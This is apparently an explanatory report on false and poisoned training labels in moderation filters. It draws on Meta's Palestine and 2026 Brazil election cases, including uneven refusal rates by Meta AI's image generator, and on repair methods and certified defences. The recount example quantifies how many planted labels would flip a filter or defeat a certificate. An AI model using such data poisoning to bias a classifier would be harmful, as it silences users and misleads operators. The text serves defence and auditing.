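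BSR traced the hashtag block to an employee of an outsourcing contractor. The employee had taken terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group, and added the mosque's hashtag to a list of blocked terms. The case closely resembles the faulty keyword list described above. One person's action affected a whole political and religious subject, and an outside test would have shown a severe, concentrated error. Tracing the term to its source revealed an innocent explanation that could not have been found from the effect alone.

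BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and more often left up Hebrew content that broke its rules. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software searched for violations much more actively in Arabic. Meta also might not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. A reviewer who misreads a dialect makes content-dependent errors, like the annotators in the 2019 study of African American English.

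BSR found no intentional bias at Meta but several instances of unintentional bias that harmed Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. Civil society groups objected to the word "unintentional". They had complained about the treatment of Palestinian posts for years and argued that Meta's failure to end it made the bias intentional. Their argument supports holding Meta responsible, since a company that has been warned repeatedly can't claim ignorance, but it doesn't show that anyone falsified training labels. BSR didn't report any such falsification either, so the case is not a demonstrated example of label poisoning. Meta paid for the review, which is a reason for some caution about the conclusion on intent, although BSR's other findings were critical of the company.

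### Brazil's presidential election of October 2026

In October 2026, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of favouring his opponent, the senator Flávio Bolsonaro, before the runoff on 25 October. The complaint covered advertising accounts, the reach of posts, networks of fake profiles and the image generator in Meta AI, the company's assistant. On 15 October, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze of the Superior Electoral Court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally.

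Users made similar complaints. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) describes more than 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, restrictions and sudden drops in reach, over 90% of them from Lula supporters. Some activists' posts had apparently been mistaken for terrorist content or child abuse material. CTRL+Z, an organisation Dias co-founded and directs, collected the reports through a survey. The reports are good leads for an investigation, but they can't show unequal treatment on their own, because equal treatment would have produced the same 90% if nine-tenths of the people who heard about the survey supported Lula.

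*Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições* (Abrão, 2026) reports that Meta admitted several errors and denied any political motive. In the most serious case, Meta said, an automated sweep on 23 September for fraudulent ads imitating government programmes misclassified a legitimate ad from Lula's campaign. The system then wrongly treated earlier restrictions on the account as serious violations and disabled it for a little over an hour. Meta had carried out the sweep under an agreement with the Brazilian government's own legal office, and the agreement acknowledged that stricter filters might catch legitimate ads.

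Meta said other faults were unrelated to Brazil. ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) reports that one froze view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries, and another disrupted an advertising tool for a day. It also cites a Brazilian newspaper's report on leaked messages in which Meta employees acknowledged restrictions on the Lula campaign's ability to promote posts. The company's engineers attributed the restrictions to system failures. A lawyer interviewed in *Advogado aponta indícios de tratamento desigual da Meta* (Beija, 2026) thought the messages showed awareness of the faults but did not prove deliberate favouritism.

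In an opinion of 21 October, prosecutors argued that Meta's systems still responded differently depending on the candidate, which "reduces the credibility of the claim of simple random failure". *MPE diz ao TSE que Meta descumpriu ordem sobre isonomia* (Macia, 2026) reports two of their examples: the automatic translation of Instagram comments, and a claim by Lula's campaign that general requests for images about the presidency or the election had produced pictures with the number 22, Bolsonaro's number on the ballot. The prosecutors wanted specific technical explanations and asked the court to fine Meta.

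Their argument holds for random failures, which should affect both candidates about equally, just as random label errors affect both topics in the earlier table. But a difference between candidates could still come from an honest error that depends on content, and Meta's explanation of the image generator describes one. According to Abrão, the software blocked requests containing "Lula", "Bolsonaro" or either candidate's full name. It did not always recognise a common first name next to a ballot number, so "Flávio" with his number could get through, and so could "Luiz" with Lula's.

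This rule could easily have had a one-sided effect, even though it looks even-handed. Brazilians usually call the president "Lula", which the software blocked, and many call his opponent "Flávio", which it did not. The rule could therefore explain a large gap in refusals without any political motive. It explains less well why, as Dias reports, the assistant kept producing images of Bolsonaro, but not of Lula, after Meta had announced a correction. It also does not explain why general requests reportedly produced the number 22.

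Meta's own data later confirmed a large gap. Before the corrections, Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of those about the other, according to the summary of the ruling in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). The summary does not name the candidates beside the figures. A gap of this size rules out chance, but the auditor would still need the wording of the requests. Meta's account would become much more credible if the refusals followed the blocked names almost perfectly, and much less credible if the software treated identically worded requests differently.

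The court ruled unanimously on 10 November, after Lula won the election. It fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, for complying late or only partly with its orders. Justice Bellizze found no evidence so far that the company had tried to influence the result, and wrote, "Such a conclusion would require compelling evidence of intent" (quoted in Hughes (2026), *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*). Meta again denied any bias, and had earlier cited a prosecutors' opinion that it said recognised its good faith, as Correio do Povo's *Meta nega tratamento desigual entre Flávio e Lula* reports.

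The ruling does not settle whether Meta favoured a candidate. The Lula campaign had used a fast procedure that does not allow expert technical examination, and according to the TSE's summary, the fine has no connection with any intention to favour a candidate. The judges worked from documents supplied by Meta that had serious problems. Some were in a foreign language, the log times were in the Pacific time zone, and about a fifth of the entries in a report on suspended ads were incomplete. Macia adds that the early reports did not separate posts removed on a court's orders from those the platform removed on its own initiative. An auditor could not determine from such records who changed what, or why.

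The dispute has also not been shown to involve label poisoning. The known faults involved a fraud filter, an image generator, view counts and advertising tools. False training labels could in principle have caused the fraud filter's mistake, but there is no mention of anyone examining its labels in the court's summary or the prosecutors' reported arguments.

Investigators may learn more from an inquiry that Brazil's Federal Police opened on the day of the ruling into suspected foreign interference in the election and whether anyone manipulated platform algorithms to help or hurt a candidate (Lourenço, 2026, *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*). *Meta é alvo de 11 ações no TSE sobre eleições presidenciais* (Imirante, 2026) counted 11 cases against Meta in the electoral court over the presidential race by 14 November. To test for label poisoning, investigators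 would need the fraud filter's training labels, a record of who changed them and the labelling instructions in force at the time.

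## Repairing the filter and protecting its labels

An operator can start repairs before the auditor has determined whether anyone tampered with the labels, because the filter's errors harm users either way. The operator first sends posts on the affected topic to human reviewers and saves the evidence, since correcting the labels would overwrite it. It then corrects or deletes the suspect labels, retrains the filter and tests it on posts not used in the investigation. It restores the posts and accounts it wrongly acted against last, because the old filter might flag the restored posts again.

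### Stopping the harm and keeping the evidence

If 0.2% of posts concern the recount, a platform with 10 million posts a day gets 20,000 of them daily. At two minutes each, reading them all would take about 83 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. If the filter flags 40% of them and reviewers read only those, about 33 reviewers are enough. Flagged posts should stay up without a warning or demotion until a reviewer decides, or the delay will suppress them. The reviewers should not come from the suspect label source or see the filter's score. Switching the filter off for the topic would be cheaper but would let through disinformation about the recount.

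The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes an error that lasted because nobody took this step. A reviewer at Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence to a bank of banned images, and software then removed matching copies from Facebook. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210. The appeals alerted Meta's engineers, but a month later the image was still in the bank, and Meta acted only after the Board took up the case. An image bank finds copies instead of learning from labels, but a wrong entry, like a false label, affects many posts.

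The operator preserves the evidence by making read-only copies of the training set, the annotators' votes, the guidelines, the model, the thresholds and the access logs. It also suspends routine deletion and asks its contractors to do the same. It should revoke suspect accounts' access but keep their history.

### Relabelling or deleting

In the recount example, 220 of the training set's 400 posts on the topic are labelled "disinformation", and 200 of those are true posts that someone added with false labels. Relabelling one of these posts lowers the score more than deleting it, because relabelling also adds a "factual" label. To bring the simple filter's score below 0.5, the operator would have to delete 41 of the falsely labelled posts or relabel 21.

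Deleting all 200 posts returns the score to its original 0.10. Relabelling them all lowers it to 20/400, or 0.05, because the 200 true posts that someone selected and added are still in the training set. This makes the filter slightly too lenient on the topic. Deletion therefore suits planted posts, while relabelling suits ordinary posts with altered labels.

The choice also depends on what the panel can establish. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) points out that when there are only two labels, knowing that one is wrong is enough to identify the right one. But disputed claims and jokes may fit neither label, so the operator should delete the labels on those items.

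Deleting mislabeled examples can also make a classifier less accurate. In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) replaced 60% of a set of training photographs with arbitrarily labeled pictures that belonged to none of its categories. The classifier was 95.1% accurate when trained on the full set, but 91.0% accurate when retrained without the added pictures. The researchers suggest that even pictures with meaningless labels had helped it learn what images look like. A filter built on a language model has already learned a great deal about text, so it may lose less accuracy.

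Rechecking only the labels that caused complaints can create the opposite bias. In the suspect batch described earlier, the panel changed 58 labels from "disinformation" to "factual" and 5 the other way. An operator that reviewed only "disinformation" labels would fix the 58 and miss the 5. The panel should recheck both kinds, which is practical when a topic has only 400 posts.

Automatic correction carries a similar risk. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) deleted the examples whose labels their detection tool had flagged, then retrained image classifiers. Accuracy rose in all 22 tests, by an average of 11.5 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random examples did not help. But in 11 of those tests, 6% of the flagged labels were in fact correct, compared with 15% for confident learning. The tool's proposed replacement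 was correct for a median of 73% of the wrong labels.

Suppose a tool flags 200 of the recount labels as false and is right about 94% of them. It finds 188 of the 200 false labels and wrongly flags 12 of the 20 correct "disinformation" labels. If the operator reverses all 200 flagged labels, the topic again has 20 "disinformation" labels out of 400 and a score of 0.05, the same as after a perfect correction. But 12 of those 20 labels are on true posts, and 12 pieces of disinformation are labeled "factual", which someone would notice only by reading the posts.

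### Retraining and testing again

Retraining from the original language model is the most reliable repair but can take a lot of computation. Machine unlearning takes less and adjusts the existing model to remove the influence of particular training examples. Santana and Cordeiro compared five such methods on image classifiers. One briefly continued training with random labels on the suspect pictures. When half the labels were wrong in ways that depended on the picture, this method came within about three percentage points of full retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

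Other results are less encouraging. *Position* (2026) cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even though every example the methods were given to forget was poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied considerably with the type of poisoning and the setting. An operator could use unlearning as a stopgap while retraining the filter, but should not assume that the effects of the poisoning are gone.

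Investigators will probably not find every false label. Goel and colleagues tested how much a partial clean-up helps by swapping the labels on half the cat and dog pictures in a training set. When they retrained the model without the false labels they had found, its accuracy on cats and dogs rose steadily with the share found. When they instead poisoned pictures with a hidden trigger, retraining brought no improvement until they had found at least 80% of the poisoned pictures. Another method, which weakens the parts of the model most affected by the bad examples, removed the trigger after they had found only 10%, but it did not help with swapped labels. The researchers suspect that a trigger depends on a few of the model's weights, while the effect of swapped labels is spread over many. Removing only some of the false labels is therefore worthwhile, although it may leave some damage.

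The operator should then test the repaired filter on new posts, because it may do better on the posts that helped the investigation identify the suspect labels. If it flags 6 of 300 new true posts about the recount, its topic false positive rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%, well below the earlier 40%. The test should also include false posts, to check that the filter still catches disinformation. If it used to miss 10% of disinformation about the recount and now misses 45%, the correction went too far.

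Before resuming automatic action, the operator can run the new filter alongside the human reviewers for a week or two and compare their verdicts.

### Restoring posts and accounts

The operator should run the repaired filter on every recount post that the old one acted against, and have people review those with a changed verdict and a sample of the rest. Waiting for appeals would miss many wrong decisions. In the cartoon case, Meta eventually reversed the removals that nobody had successfully appealed, along with the resulting penalties on users' accounts. The operator should also reverse mistaken warnings and demotions.

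Other corrections have been incomplete. Belshaw's *You can't tech your way out of problems the tech didn't create* quotes a 2020 account by Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group EFF. Facebook had accidentally removed the accounts of dozens of Tunisian journalists and activists during an operation against election misinformation in ten African countries, and it restored only some of them.

Poor records can make a full correction impossible. Facebook once lost its moderators' guidance on a policy exception for three years, and the error was discovered through a post about the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. The Verge Today reported that the company told the Oversight Board it was "not technically feasible" to find out how many other posts it had wrongly removed.

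If the operator trains the next filter on past removals, each wrongful removal left uncorrected becomes another false label. When the operator restores the posts, it should therefore also correct the labels it derived from their removal.

### Controls on labelling

Seven measures can make false labels harder to introduce or easier to notice:

| Measure | What it helps to stop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
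| A provenance record that nobody can edit silently | Hidden changes to labels | Secure storage of annotators' data |
| Several independent labels per post | One careless or dishonest annotator | Two to five times the labelling work |
| Politically mixed panels | A bias that one side shares | Harder recruitment and slower verdicts |
| A limit on each source's share of a topic | One source deciding a topic alone | Discarding some good labels |
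| Hidden test posts | Annotators who repeatedly mislabel a topic | New posts with independently established verdicts |
| A second approver for guideline changes | One person rewriting the rules | Delays during fast-moving events |
| Alarms on topic false positive rates | Damage that continues unnoticed | Frequent checks on many topics |

The operator can protect the provenance record by including in each new entry a fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone alters an old entry, its fingerprint will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. A person with full control of the database could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the operator should send the latest one to an outside organisation every day. Auditors can then detect later edits, but they can't tell from the record whether a label was originally correct.

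Collecting several labels per post helps only if the operator assigns the posts to labellers. Otherwise a small dishonest group can pick out the posts about the recount and outvote everyone else on them. Collecting five labels for each of 100,000 posts would take 500,000 labels. If the operator collected five for each of 5,000 political posts and one for each of the rest, it would need only 120,000.

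Independent votes don't remove a bias that most annotators share, so the panel should be politically mixed. Its members also need to understand the language of the material they label. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites a study that found biased and inaccurate labels in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili datasets, partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak those languages. York and McSherry recommend that platforms regularly audit outside vendors as well as their own systems.

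Limiting each source's share of the labels helps even if nobody has detected the false ones. If no source can supply more than 20% of a topic's labels, a dishonest source could add only 50 false labels to the 200 honest ones on the recount. The score would be 70/250, or 0.28, instead of 0.55. Two dishonest sources at the limit would raise it to 0.46, and three to 0.64. Contractors that rely on the same fact-check or labelling model should count as one source, since one mistake could affect them all.

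Hidden test posts are posts with known verdicts that the operator mixes into an annotator's normal work. They have to cover sensitive topics, because 100 posts chosen at random would usually include none about the recount. In a test with ten recount posts, an honest annotator who makes mistakes 10% of the time would get five or more wrong only about twice in 1,000 tests, while someone who falsified half the labels would get that many wrong 62% of the time. The test can show that an annotator's labels are unreliable, but not whether the errors were deliberate.

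Changes to guidelines, keyword lists and prompts affect many labels at once, so a second person should approve them. In an emergency, one person could make a temporary change that expires after two days unless someone else confirms it. Requiring a second approver won't prevent every error, because that person may share the first one's misunderstanding or approve a change without reading it. Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image could enter that bank, yet the cartoon got in, though one failure doesn't show how many errors the rule prevented.

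### Alarms that lead to action

Appeals can help detect bad labels with little extra work. Meta's reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Some teams also identified content that received many appeals within 48 hours. These changes address the delay in the cartoon case, but Meta gave no results showing how well they worked. It also declined to publish error rates for each policy's image banks, arguing that the figures could mislead without context.

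An alarm based on appeals can miss topics on which few people appeal, so an operator also needs to check posts at random. It might test 100 new true posts on each of 40 topics every week and raise an alarm if the filter flags seven or more on any topic. If the normal false positive rate is 2%, this would produce about one false alarm every six weeks. A topic with a rate of 8% would trigger the alarm in a given week 70% of the time, and within two weeks 91% of the time. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to establish that 4,000 posts are true each week. Testing only the most sensitive topics every week would reduce it.

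The Oversight Board had asked Meta to continuously check a representative sample of its automated removals and reverse the mistakes it found. In its *Multiple Case Decision*, the Board considered that Meta had not addressed this recommendation. An alarm also needs to go to a named person with the authority to pause the filter on a topic, since Meta's engineers received an alert about the cartoon and the removals continued.

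### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that a verdict would stay the same even if someone altered a certain number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced an influential method that splits the training data into k parts, using a fixed calculation on each example to choose its part. The operator trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new post. Adding or deleting an example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

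Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that a post is factual. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so after 12 changes the result is 26 to 24. A thirteenth change produces a tie. The general formula is:

certified number of changes = (winning votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down

The value of t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise, so the verdict survives 12 or 13 changes, depending on t. In the basic method, reversing a label counts as two changes because it amounts to deleting one example and adding another. A second version assigns posts to parts without looking at their labels, so a reversed label affects only one model. The verdict then survives 12 or 13 reversed labels, but this version assumes that nobody adds posts.

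The attack in the recount example added 200 posts, far more than the certificate covers, so the verdict might stay the same but isn't guaranteed to. If the 200 were spread evenly, each model would train on about four false labels and four correct ones for posts about the recount, which could change most of the votes.

With 50 models, even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 25 changes. To certify 200, an operator would need at least 400 models that all agree. Each would train on only about 250 of the 100,000 posts, and at least half would have none of the 200 honest posts about the recount in their training data.

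Levine and Feizi tested both versions of the method on a standard set of 50,000 training photographs. With 50 models, the basic version was right 70.2% of the time, and half the test pictures had correct verdicts that would survive nine added or deleted training examples. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and half the pictures had correct verdicts that would survive only five such changes. The version for reversed labels did much better. With 1,000 models, it was right 89.0% of the time, and half the test pictures had correct verdicts that would survive 392 reversed labels.

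Researchers have since found stronger guarantees that need fewer models. The original method assumes that one false label can always change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many false labels it would take to change each model's vote, in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. If each model in the 50-model example took four, changing 13 votes would take 52. The verdict would then stay the same with up to 51 reversed labels instead of 12, even if the runner-up wins ties.

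On the same photographs, their method certified pictures against a median of 219 reversed labels with 10 models and 173 with 1,000. A single model trained on all the data could certify some pictures against 1,000 reversed labels, or 2% of the training set. The main results are exact only for a neural network of infinite width, which is a mathematical idealisation, and all the tests used images. The calculations cover reversed labels but not added posts, so the method would not protect against the attack in the recount example.

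A certificate doesn't protect against bias in the operator's own rules, because it guarantees only that the verdict matches the one the original labels would have produced. If the guidelines require annotators to mark every true post about the recount as disinformation, all 50 models may learn to flag such posts. The vote would then be 50 to 0, and the wrong verdict would receive the strongest possible certificate. The same problem arises if someone falsified the labels before the operator calculated the certificate.

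### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI systems, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the manipulation of their training data. Article 10 sets standards for training data, including how developers label it and check it for bias, so it also covers honest errors that Article 15 would not cover.

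These duties probably don't apply to most disinformation filters. They cover high-risk systems, such as those that analyse CVs, mark school exams or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, doesn't include content moderation. It does include systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so a filter that an operator deliberately used to help a candidate might qualify, but operators normally use disinformation filters to enforce their content rules. The Digital Services Act is more relevant to ordinary moderation by large platforms.

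The duties don't yet apply, even to systems that clearly count as high-risk. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply, the one on quality management.
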